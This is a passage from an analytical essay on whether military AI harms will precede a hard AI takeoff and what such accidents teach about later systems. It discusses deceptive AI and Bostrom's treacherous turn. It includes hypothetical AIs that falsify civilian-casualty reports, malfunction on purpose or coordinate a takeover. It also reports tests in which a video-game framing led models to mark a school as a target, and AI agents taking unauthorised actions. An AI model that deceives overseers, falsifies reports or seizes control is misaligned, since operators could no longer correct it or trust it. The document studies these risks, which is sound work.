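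Slow military procurement is another reason to think a takeoff would come first. An army that takes five years to approve new software may still be using an old generation of AI when a company trains the one that starts a takeoff. The old American target database is some evidence for this, since its replacement is years behind schedule. But the same military was using Claude in the Iran campaign, and Kempkey and colleagues find that the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles for AI weapons from years to months. Procurement is slow mostly in peacetime, when military AI would do less damage anyway.

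Secrecy, by contrast, hides AI's role in a harm without preventing the harm. After the Barisha raid, it kept AI's involvement hidden for almost seven years. Kempkey and colleagues describe three problems that would arise in a war zone: outsiders may not see that a system has gone wrong, may be unable to show that AI was responsible, and may have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down. They add that satellite images and AI analysis of public information could make it easier to see that a system has gone wrong.

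Larger harms are also harder to hide. A government can keep secret which software found a vehicle, but it can hardly hide thousands of civilian deaths. Secrecy is therefore more likely to keep small harms from being recognised than to keep a large one from being noticed.

The last part of the case is that an AI might deceive its developers. An AI with aims that its developers would reject has a reason to behave well as long as they can switch it off. If it pretends well enough, its first openly hostile act might be the only one it needs, and there would be no failed attempt to learn from.

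This reasoning applies only to AI systems that have hostile intentions to hide. A targeting program can mistake a hospital for a barracks without hiding anything, and a future system's skill at deception would not prevent that mistake. If the argument is right, early warnings of deliberate AI hostility are less likely, but the chance of accidents is unchanged.

### Would missing warnings mean a sudden jump?

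Kokotajlo and two other AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, argued online about deceptive AI soon after the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Hubinger had claimed that a warning shot was unlikely if the first advanced AI was deceptive and its developers missed this in training. He reasoned that the deceptive systems, once released, could coordinate, turn on people all at once and prevent anyone from undoing the result.

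Shah objected that this scenario rests on an unstated assumption of a sudden leap in capability, in which AI systems as a group go from barely being able to deceive anybody to carrying out a perfectly coordinated revolt. If capability rises gradually, AI systems should at some stage deceive people about smaller things and get caught. Humans constantly deceive one another without being able to take over the world, and Shah saw no reason for AI to be different.

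Kokotajlo thought the warnings could be missing even if AI abilities improved gradually. He separated three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work. If all three improve smoothly but the ability to take over comes last, any AI that could make a serious attempt would already be good at hiding its intentions and judging when to wait. The first attempt would then succeed. He compared this to a mutiny, in which a ship's crew may grow more disloyal and better organised day by day while the captain sees nothing, because the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

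Kokotajlo argues that AI systems will have good judgement before they have the power to do harm, but in titotal's model at least a few powerful systems always judge their chances badly. Nobody has a way to measure which is true of future AI.

Shah accepted that an AI takeover attempt might resemble the mutiny. He agreed that there might never be an AI that tries to take over the world and fails, but he didn't think this mattered much, because he expected warnings from lesser acts. For example, an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo replied that the company would probably shut the AI down for this, which gives the AI a reason not to try it. He still expected some lesser warnings, but he thought they would make institutions only moderately more cautious, while Shah expected a major increase in caution.

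Asked for numbers, Shah gave these:

| Kind of warning shot | Shah's example | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot knowingly hides dust under a rug | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from everyone | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

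The numbers are one researcher's guesses from several years ago. They assume no discontinuity, and that nobody has solved the problem in practice by the time AI able to do each level of damage is doing a significant amount of work. Even so, the answer they give depends heavily on the size of the warning, since Shah was nearly certain there would be some warning but doubted there would be one of the largest kind. His example of major damage could easily involve a military system.

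Hubinger defined a warning shot as an obvious, real-world harm that a deployed system causes through the problem in question. He thought a small one was more likely than a failed takeover, but even by this definition he expected none for deception. Kokotajlo asked whether that was at least plausible without an unlikely discontinuity, and Shah said no.

Kokotajlo illustrated the dispute's practical importance with an invented company, OpenSoft, that has built an AI far larger than any before. Critics fear that the AI is already deceptive and dangerous. The company answers that progress is gradual, that gradual progress would have produced warning shots, and that there haven't been any, so it can safely release the system. Shah found the story quite likely and said he might make similar arguments himself, though he would base them on past trends and use them only to argue against the danger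 of catastrophe, not the possibility of deception.

A lack of warnings is some evidence of safety if Shah is right, but if Kokotajlo is right, it is nearly worthless as evidence about the most dangerous systems, because an unsafe AI that was waiting to act would look the same as a safe one. In that case, even a long war in which military AI never disobeyed would be little evidence about whether a much more capable AI could be trusted.

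### How war could bring a takeoff closer

A war can cause harm from military AI and speed up AI development at the same time, so the harm and a hard takeoff are connected, although this section has so far treated them separately.

Kempkey and colleagues study conflicts other than direct wars between great powers, such as civil wars, proxy wars and the war in Ukraine. They think it is nearly certain that these conflicts speed up the development and spread of military AI. Armies test systems in combat, and rivals see what works and then spend more on their own. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

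Better drones don't design better AI, so getting from military AI to a takeoff takes a further step, which might be a belief among leaders that AI decides wars. Kempkey and colleagues expect leaders in a conflict to become more inclined to think that an early lead in powerful AI would give a lasting, perhaps irreversible, military advantage. Leaders who believe this have a reason to scale up AI quickly and to use it before safety work is finished. If they gave AI companies more money, chips and electricity to do this, a war could bring forward the kind of research that leads to a takeoff.

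Each link is open to doubt. Kempkey and colleagues cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that there is no AI arms race in the strict sense because military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races. Companies already compete hard for commercial reasons, so much of the investment might have happened without any war, and military demand may add little. A big enough war could even delay a takeoff by destroying power stations or cutting off the supply of chips.

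If the link does hold, harm coming first is less reassuring. Suppose, with invented dates, that a takeoff would have started in 2036. A war breaks out in 2029, autonomous weapons kill thousands of civilians in 2030, and the rush to build better AI moves the takeoff to 2032. The harm still came first, but the war that caused it cut the time people had to act on it from six years to two.

Kempkey and colleagues also suggest that war could make a loss of control more likely. Besides hasty deployment, they describe how a government worn down by a long conflict might let AI fill jobs in intelligence, coordination and command. Such a job would give a system with hidden aims more information and authority, and fewer people would be left to supervise it. The effect might be small, or even reversed, if AI helped officials do their jobs instead of replacing them. They call this the most speculative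 part of their work and don't try to quantify it.

### When the harms themselves become the catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the early harm and the later catastrophe need not be separate events, although the question of order assumes they are. On what she calls the decisive view, an existential catastrophe from AI is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

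Her analysis treats the world as connected systems, chiefly the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance in one spreads to the others and grows as each failure adds to the next. Past a critical threshold, even a small shock can change the whole system. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that combines three problems, none of which would end civilisation alone: AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids.

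In such a story, military AI is one source of damage among several. For example, mistaken strikes could make a conflict harder to resolve, and governments could use the conflict to justify more surveillance at home and faster use of AI in the army, which would lead to more mistakes. If a collapse followed, the harm would have been the first stage of the catastrophe, so it would make no sense to ask whether it came before. There might also never be a takeoff.

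Kasirzadeh's story shows that this kind of catastrophe is conceivable, but it doesn't show that it is likely. Many societies have recovered from wars that destroyed their cities and economies. She allows for temporary recoveries but supposes that the overall trend is towards greater fragility. For military AI to fit that pattern, damage would have to build up faster than governments, armies and survivors could undo it. The record so far is too short and too secret to tell whether it would.

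Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, suggest more modestly that present-day AI can act as an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might drive them to develop and use more dangerous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that a perceived AI arms race between countries may discourage cooperation, reward companies that neglect safety, and raise investment in autonomous weapons.

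Their claim means that military harm could come first and leave the world less prepared for a later takeoff, even if society doesn't collapse. For example, if AI-assisted attacks made two governments distrust each other, they might be unable to agree on limits when a takeoff was close.

### How near a takeoff looked in late 2026

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do its own research moved both earlier and later during 2026. In February the AI Futures Project compared its 2025 scenario with events and estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that the forecasters had moved their expected date for AI that surpasses people across a meaningful range of mental tasks from 2027 to between 2029 and 2032.

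By mid-November they had moved their dates closer again. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post about the change, links it to a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The post puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presents this as more cautious than the AI Futures Project's view. It also reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants development paused until safety and security are much better.

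These forecasters rely partly on the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it independently. Their forecasts are also mostly about when AI will reach some level of ability, not how fast it would improve from there.

One sceptical reply is that forecasters have relied on the wrong data. METR's best-known chart shows the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such charts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The tests consist mostly of tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messier. On OpenAI's own work, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would imply. The comparison covers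 only a few months and uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail.

Cunningham and colleagues come closer to testing the feedback loop itself. They estimate that each point on Epoch AI's index adds about 9% to research productivity. They base this on the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them about four times as productive. Sixteen compounded gains of 9% produce roughly that fourfold increase. To meet the 15% threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it rests on the engineers' own impressions.

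Cunningham and colleagues also find signs that the loop is getting stronger. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But they say that a lack of further easy improvements or a shortage of computing power could slow the loop. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

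Forecasts that bear on when a takeoff might come differ widely. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a chance of between 8% and 20% that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple its pace by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. The gap is partly because the questions differ and a good deal happened in the nine months between them, but it also reflects real disagreement. On the evidence of late 2026, a takeoff in 2027 is a serious possibility, and so is one in the 2030s or later.

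### The order for each kind of harm

For small harms, the order is no longer in doubt, because people have already died in attacks that depended partly on AI.

Harm on the scale of thousands of deaths is a closer race. A rough way to think about it is to compare two yearly chances. If h is the chance in any year of a mass-casualty disaster caused by military AI, and t is the chance in any year that a hard takeoff starts, and both stay constant, then the chance that the disaster comes first is about

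h ÷ (h + t)

With invented values of 5% for h and 10% for t, the chance that harm from military AI comes before a hard takeoff is one in three. If t is only 2%, the chance rises to about 70%. Nobody has a reliable figure for either h or t. Forecasters at least argue about t in public, whereas h depends on secret weapons, on which wars break out, and on whether armies field large autonomous swarms.

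A war might raise both chances together. If it doubled them, the disaster would still have a one-in-three chance of coming first, but both events would probably come sooner. If a hard takeoff happens in 2027 or 2028, a military disaster of this size will probably not precede it, because the systems most able to cause one are still missing or new. If a takeoff happens well into the 2030s, or never, the case for harm coming first is considerably stronger.

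Loss of control of a military system is the hardest harm to place in the order. A simple version could come early, for example if jamming cuts off a group of drones and they keep attacking after their operators order them back. This could happen with drones no more intelligent than today's. A military AI would deliberately resist its operators early only if it were capable enough to resist and foolish enough to do so before it could win. Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed about whether there will be a time when AI is both.

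A serious and recognisable loss of control before a takeoff is more likely to begin in a company's computers than on a battlefield, because companies test the most capable AI first and armies have strong reasons to avoid weapons they cannot control. Kempkey and colleagues count a July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among recent loss-of-control incidents. The breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating its own systems.

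## What an early military accident shows about a later takeoff

Military AI has already caused small harms. Twelve years before Minab, Nick Bostrom doubted that people would learn from such harms about the far more capable systems that might come later. In *Superintelligence*, he told a story in which everybody draws the wrong lesson from early accidents, including a military one.

### Bostrom's accident story

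*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014) reprints a story from the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" In the story, AI gradually spreads into trains, cars, household robots and autonomous military vehicles. It mostly works, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the AI in control made an error of judgement. Some people call for regulation, while others call for better-engineered, smarter systems with more common sense. Development continues, and cars crash less as their software improves, while more precise military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

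Then a group of researchers builds an early general AI that can improve itself. They test it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. Anyone who still objects is in a weak position, because earlier warnings about robots did not come true, the statistics favour smarter systems, and large industries depend on the technology. The researchers let the AI out, and humanity is doomed.

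Bostrom stresses that the people in the story reason from data and statistics instead of armchair philosophy. Their mistake is to assume that the trend they observe will continue. More intelligence makes an AI safer only up to a point, after which it makes the AI more dangerous.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls this reversal the treacherous turn. A weak AI cooperates with people, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it pursues its own goals without warning.

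The drone in the story killed civilians because it lacked an ability that a smarter drone would have, such as telling a farmer from a soldier. If an AI has goals that its makers would reject, greater intelligence doesn't correct those goals and makes the AI better at hiding them.

The AI needn't have plotted from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant and by making money, so the sponsor gets happier as the AI becomes more capable. Then it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

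An army might train a targeting system to keep the number of reported civilian deaths low. As long as the system can only choose targets, it has to choose them carefully. If it ever gains the ability to alter the reports, it can lower the number more easily by falsifying them. The army's statistics would have improved every year until then, and they would look even better once the system began changing the reports.

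Bostrom also describes how an AI might malfunction on purpose if it expects its makers to replace it with a successor that has similar goals. The engineers who examined the failure would think they had learned something from it and would trust the next system more, so even an accident investigation could mislead people. But this requires an AI that plans for what happens after its own destruction, and nothing in the record of military AI resembles that.

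John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), points out that if we accept Bostrom's argument, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and a dangerous AI might even exist already and be hiding. He would expect Bostrom to answer that a large amount of reassuring evidence should make a turn seem much less likely, but he doesn't find that answer in the chapter.

Danaher is right about evidence from behaviour if the AI can plan and can tell when people are testing it. A close-in defence gun can do neither, so nobody has to suspect it of behaving well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Researchers might also get better evidence if they could read an AI's goals from its internal workings, or observe it when it didn't know anyone was watching.

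### How far Minab fits the story

Part of the argument in Bostrom's story appeared within three weeks of the strike on the school. Albergotti wrote that AI would probably not have made the mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts hoped more AI would reduce such errors, for example by automatically comparing target records with Google Maps. The Pentagon soon announced a programme to use AI agents.

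By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Besides rechecking intelligence, Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. As in the story, engineers responded to a fatal accident by making the software more capable.

Bostrom's investigators, however, blame the AI's judgement, whereas the known error at Minab was in a record that people kept. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that the inquiry is unpublished and AI's role unresolved. Albergotti was therefore comparing AI with people, not a smarter AI with a less smart one. Even if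 smarter AI is not safer in general, he could be right that software would have spotted the school.

Along with automation, the military's remedy included tighter Central Command procedures for reviewing planned targets and updating the intelligence on them. Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, and The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials still fear that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors.

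Bostrom's story fits military AI worst on the safety trend. His characters have good statistics, which nobody has for military AI, and the figures from Somalia show the opposite trend. In the two years before Maven arrived, Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces and at least 25 civilian deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation. In the two years after, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. Looser rules for strikes may explain the whole increase, but an official could not use these figures to show that smarter weapons are safer.

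In November 2026, test results also cast doubt on the claim that AI would have recognised the school. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, gave models from eight companies satellite images of Minab, some from as recently as 2025. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that many of the models regularly marked the school as a military target. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 22 of 32 trials. *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, adds that OpenAI's models never marked the school when researchers described the task plainly. When they presented it as a video game, three OpenAI models marked the school in 28%, 41% and 34% of trials.

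These results show that whether AI would have caught it depends on which AI someone uses and how they word the request. They don't refute Albergotti, who had in mind software that could search the internet and compare old images with new ones. Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition, not performance in a real operation.

They also show that a test can mislead even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. An examiner who tried only the plain wording would have concluded that OpenAI's models never mark the school, but changing the framing exposed the error. A score of zero might even mean that the models declined the task, not that they recognised a school. Sandbox tests could therefore make an AI seem safer than it is, even if it has no hidden goals.

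Bostrom's characters eventually trust a self-improving AI because drones have become safer. Neither Albergotti nor the Pentagon draws that conclusion, and Albergotti warns that automation could, in the worst case, make deadly errors at scale. So far, the parallel extends only to the first half of the story, in which engineers respond to an accident with smarter software.

### How much an accident should change anyone's mind

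Bayes' rule gives a way to check whether an accident is evidence about a treacherous turn. Take the claim that later, much more capable systems would turn on their operators, and express belief in it as odds. Then

odds after the event = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the event if the claim is true, divided by the chance of the event if the claim is false. The numbers that follow are invented.

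Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that later AI systems would turn against people. A targeting program then mistakes a school for a barracks. Blurred images or old records cause such mistakes equally often whatever kind of AI people build ten years later. If the chance of such an accident is 30% whether or not later systems would turn against people, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. The accident may be a very good reason to distrust targeting software, but it is no evidence about whether later systems would turn.

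Suppose a drone receives an order to stop, understands it, and is able to obey, but keeps attacking. This is more likely to happen if today's training methods tend to produce systems that turn on people. Say the chance is 6% if later systems would turn on people and 2% if they would not. Seeing it happen would then triple the odds that later systems would turn on people, from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the probability from 20% to about 43%.

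In practice, investigators would find it hard to show that the drone had understood the order. Jamming could have blocked the message, or a software fault could have discarded it. Suppose such failures add 10 percentage points to both chances, and investigators can't tell them from defiance. The ratio then falls to 16 ÷ 12, or about 1.33.

| Event | Chance if later systems would turn | Chance if they would not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
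|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software mistakes a school for a barracks | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| Drone knowingly defies an order to stop | 6% | 2% | 3 | 43% |
| Drone ignores an order, cause unknown | 16% | 12% | 1.33 | 25% |

The difference between 43% and 25% comes entirely from knowing why the drone kept attacking. An army that kept its logs secret would therefore prevent everyone else from learning most of what they could from the event.

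Which order the system disobeys also matters. In another Vals experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 helped to pick out targets in synthetic drone images. The targets included two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and simulated explosives then struck them. The model then refused to continue and wrote that it was "troubled that I didn't stop sooner", NDTV reports. The refusal was disobedience, but an AI plotting against its operators has no special reason to refuse to help kill children. The likelihood ratio for a refusal like this might well be close to 1, or even below it.

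Nobody has documented a military drone that knowingly defied an order to stop. In the best-known story of this kind, told by Colonel Hamilton in 2023, an AI drone killed its operator in a simulated test. Hamilton later said he had misspoken. PJ Media's *Surprised by Peril* (2023) quotes the Royal Aeronautical Society's explanation that it was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. People could imagine such a drone just as easily if real ones would never do this, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. The closest real events happened at AI companies in 2026, when AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised.

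The same arithmetic explains the mistake in Bostrom's story. A falling number of accidents is about equally likely whether or not later AI would turn on people, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

One could argue that the ratio for the school should be slightly above 1 because errors and hidden goals may share a cause, such as training that rewards answers for looking right to whoever grades them. A bad error would then be slightly more likely in a world where later systems turn against people. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the belief from 20% to 23%. People disagree about whether errors and hidden goals share a cause, but even those who think they do should not expect one misidentified building to change their belief much.

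### Disasters from weak AI

In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason to expect that most AI disasters will be of the uninformative kind. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down, so a disaster that people survive and can study almost certainly came from a much weaker AI. They also write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, because the danger doesn't grow in proportion to ability.

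Developers could then respond to the disaster by proposing a smarter system. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI into helping make a biological weapon. The AI's developer replies that the trick worked only because the AI was too dumb to notice it, so the solution is a smarter AI. The AI was not mostly to blame at Minab, but the upgrades to Maven followed a similar logic.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, and six of the seven later Moon-landing attempts succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

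Investigators of the Minab strike traced much of what went wrong, but they mostly found failures of people and databases, which they know how to examine. If a language model's judgement had been the main cause, they might have been able to explain much less.

The argument's weak point is its claim that a truly dangerous AI would not blunder. In titotal's models, the first AIs to attack usually do blunder, and Shah put the chance of a failed takeover attempt at 20%. Such an attempt would be direct evidence that the AI's more capable successors could be dangerous too. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out a clearer warning than those so far, but they advise against waiting for one.

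Their argument is also about what a disaster would prove, which is separate from how politicians would use it. They concede that a minor catastrophe caused by a dumb AI could still lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government already wanted one. They cite the American decision to topple the largely unrelated government of Iraq after the September 11, 2001 attacks as a precedent.

### What carries over to a takeoff

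An accident that provides no evidence about whether an AI has treacherous goals can still provide evidence about how people behave around AI. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that organisations under pressure let their checks on AI lapse. They think a failure like the one at Minab has a 40% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Such a failure is four times as likely if the claim is true, so seeing one should raise their estimate to 80%.

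The update should be smaller for organisations less like the one that failed, such as AI companies. Their staff know the technology well and may trust it less, and a company can halt a training run without losing a war. For AI companies the likelihood ratio might be only 1.5, which would raise the belief from 50% to 60%.

The habit of approving whatever a machine proposes would carry over from military AI to a takeoff. The journalist Katrina Manson describes an American artillery targeter who at first distrusted the targeting software and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. The Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models to it and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). A headquarters would need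 five times as many reviewers to give every target the same attention. AI researchers would face the same problem in a takeoff, when AI might write code and design experiments much faster than anyone could read them. David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, uses the term "cognitive off-loading" for the way people can feel detached from a decision because a machine has done the thinking, The Decoder reports.

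Competition is another factor. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, when it was increasingly worried about China's military technology. In March 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person had done in two weeks, for twice as many targets, work that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months. This is a seller's boast, but it shows what he expects the customer to value. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* also reports that Google left Maven after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against it, and Palantir took over. Similarly, if one company alone stopped work during a takeoff, a competitor might carry on.

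The Patriot shootings of 2003 show how slowly an organisation can react to a faulty system. The army failed to prevent another shooting ten days after the first, although it could have switched the batteries to a safer mode and had strong reason to protect its own side's pilots. In a hard takeoff that lasted six weeks, ten days would be almost a quarter of the time available.

The technical cause of an accident is much less relevant to a later takeoff. When an old target list includes a school, the remedy is better records, and a check against Google Maps might well have found the school in Minab. An AI's goals can't be checked that way. Engineers could repair every fault that contributed to the strike and still have no method for detecting a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to.

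Even the institutional lessons are limited, because Maven's mistakes don't adapt to the people looking for them. A second reviewer who looks at the same old record afresh has a fair chance of noticing the football pitch, but an AI that wanted to deceive its reviewers could tailor its answers to both of them. An organisation's failure to catch honest mistakes is therefore evidence that it would struggle to catch a deceptive AI, but learning to catch them is much weaker evidence that it would succeed.

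## Whether visible military harm draws attention to a takeoff or away from it

An accident involving military AI can change how much people worry about a hard takeoff, even if it is poor evidence about that risk. If a mistaken strike by an AI system killed hundreds of people, voters who had never thought about superintelligence might start to. They might just as easily decide that the danger from AI is bad targeting and lose interest in its other risks.

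### Crowding out and spillover

A military AI disaster could crowd out concern about a takeoff, meaning that concern about one risk displaces concern about the other. People would demand better target checks or a ban on autonomous weapons, and would think less about a takeoff than they would have without the disaster. The disaster could instead cause spillover, where concern about one risk raises concern about another, and people would think more about both. It might also have no effect on how people see a takeoff, because most of them would never connect the two.

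A smaller share of attention isn't enough to show crowding out. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends four days a year on military AI and four on the risk of a takeoff, and after a disaster it spends twelve and six. The share spent on takeoff risk has fallen from a half to a third, but the committee now spends 50% more time on it. If time on takeoff risk had instead fallen from four days to two, that would look like crowding out, unless the committee had been about to drop the subject anyway.

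Visible military harm could plausibly draw attention away from a takeoff or toward it. It could draw attention away because time and money are limited, and a vivid event can lead people to think of "AI risk" as that kind of harm. But a disaster could also make people distrust AI in general, or doubt that anyone is in charge of it. They might then worry about a takeoff too, even if a simple database error caused the accident.

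### The dispute of 2023

The argument about distraction was first made about warnings of future risk, rather than about present harm. In the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI, and leading researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Deborah Raji replied that this talk drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions about people's lives.

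*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether talk of existential risk caused the effects that critics blame on it, and whether those effects would distract anyone from present harms. One alleged effect is more hype and investment. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. Similarly, if people worry more about a takeoff in the months after a military disaster, the cause may be that AI has become more capable, rather than the disaster itself. More capable AI would also make armies use it more.

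Events after the spring of 2023 gave the critics little support. Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright rose, and prominent critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by about half a standard deviation, but they did not clearly tend to fall when interest in extinction rose. These measures are crude, since many things affect searches and follower counts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, later said publicly that he had been wrong. In his view, people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction had often helped each other in policy debates, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

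### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw no headlines. The others each saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

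Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines affected the average rating.

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
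| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction and had no consistent effect on their worry about present harms. The only sign of crowding out was the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed significance in the second experiment and disappeared in the larger third one. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

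These experiments tested whether stories about extinction displace concern about present harms. A military disaster would raise the reverse question of whether a present harm displaces concern about a takeoff, and the answer could be different. People encounter present harms in the news and at work, so a few headlines about extinction may not displace that concern. Concern about a takeoff rests on an argument about something nobody has seen, so a story about dead schoolchildren might displace it more easily. But the first experiment also found that alarm about extinction slightly raised people's estimates of AI's capacity for immediate harm. If alarm about one kind of AI harm spreads to others, a military disaster might also raise concern about a takeoff.

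Hoes and Gilardi's data could provide a partial answer. The participants who read only about immediate risks also rated existential ones, so anyone can compare their ratings with those of people who read nothing. The article's main text gives no estimate of this effect, but the data are public. But the headlines were about harms such as bias and misinformation, which may not affect people the way deaths in a war do.

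The ratings also did not require participants to choose between risks, so someone could give both bias and extinction a nine out of ten. Concern about one risk is more likely to crowd out concern about another when people have to choose.

### Concrete harms and distant dangers

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

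Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about existential risk came last of the six, but the scores are relative, so they may still have an effect. Most of the paper's authors work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, and the paper argues for a strategy as well as reporting a test.

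Their explanation is that people respond to things they can easily picture and relate to themselves. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides by teenagers who had confided in chatbots. They hope that anger about such harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the largest risks. Their survey didn't test this, because it measured which message people preferred, not whether a message about jobs made anyone care about extinction.

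A military disaster only partly fits this explanation. A bombed school is easy to picture, but for most Americans a school in southern Iran is far away. A disaster that killed American soldiers or hit an American city would probably draw much more attention, even if AI played a smaller part in it.

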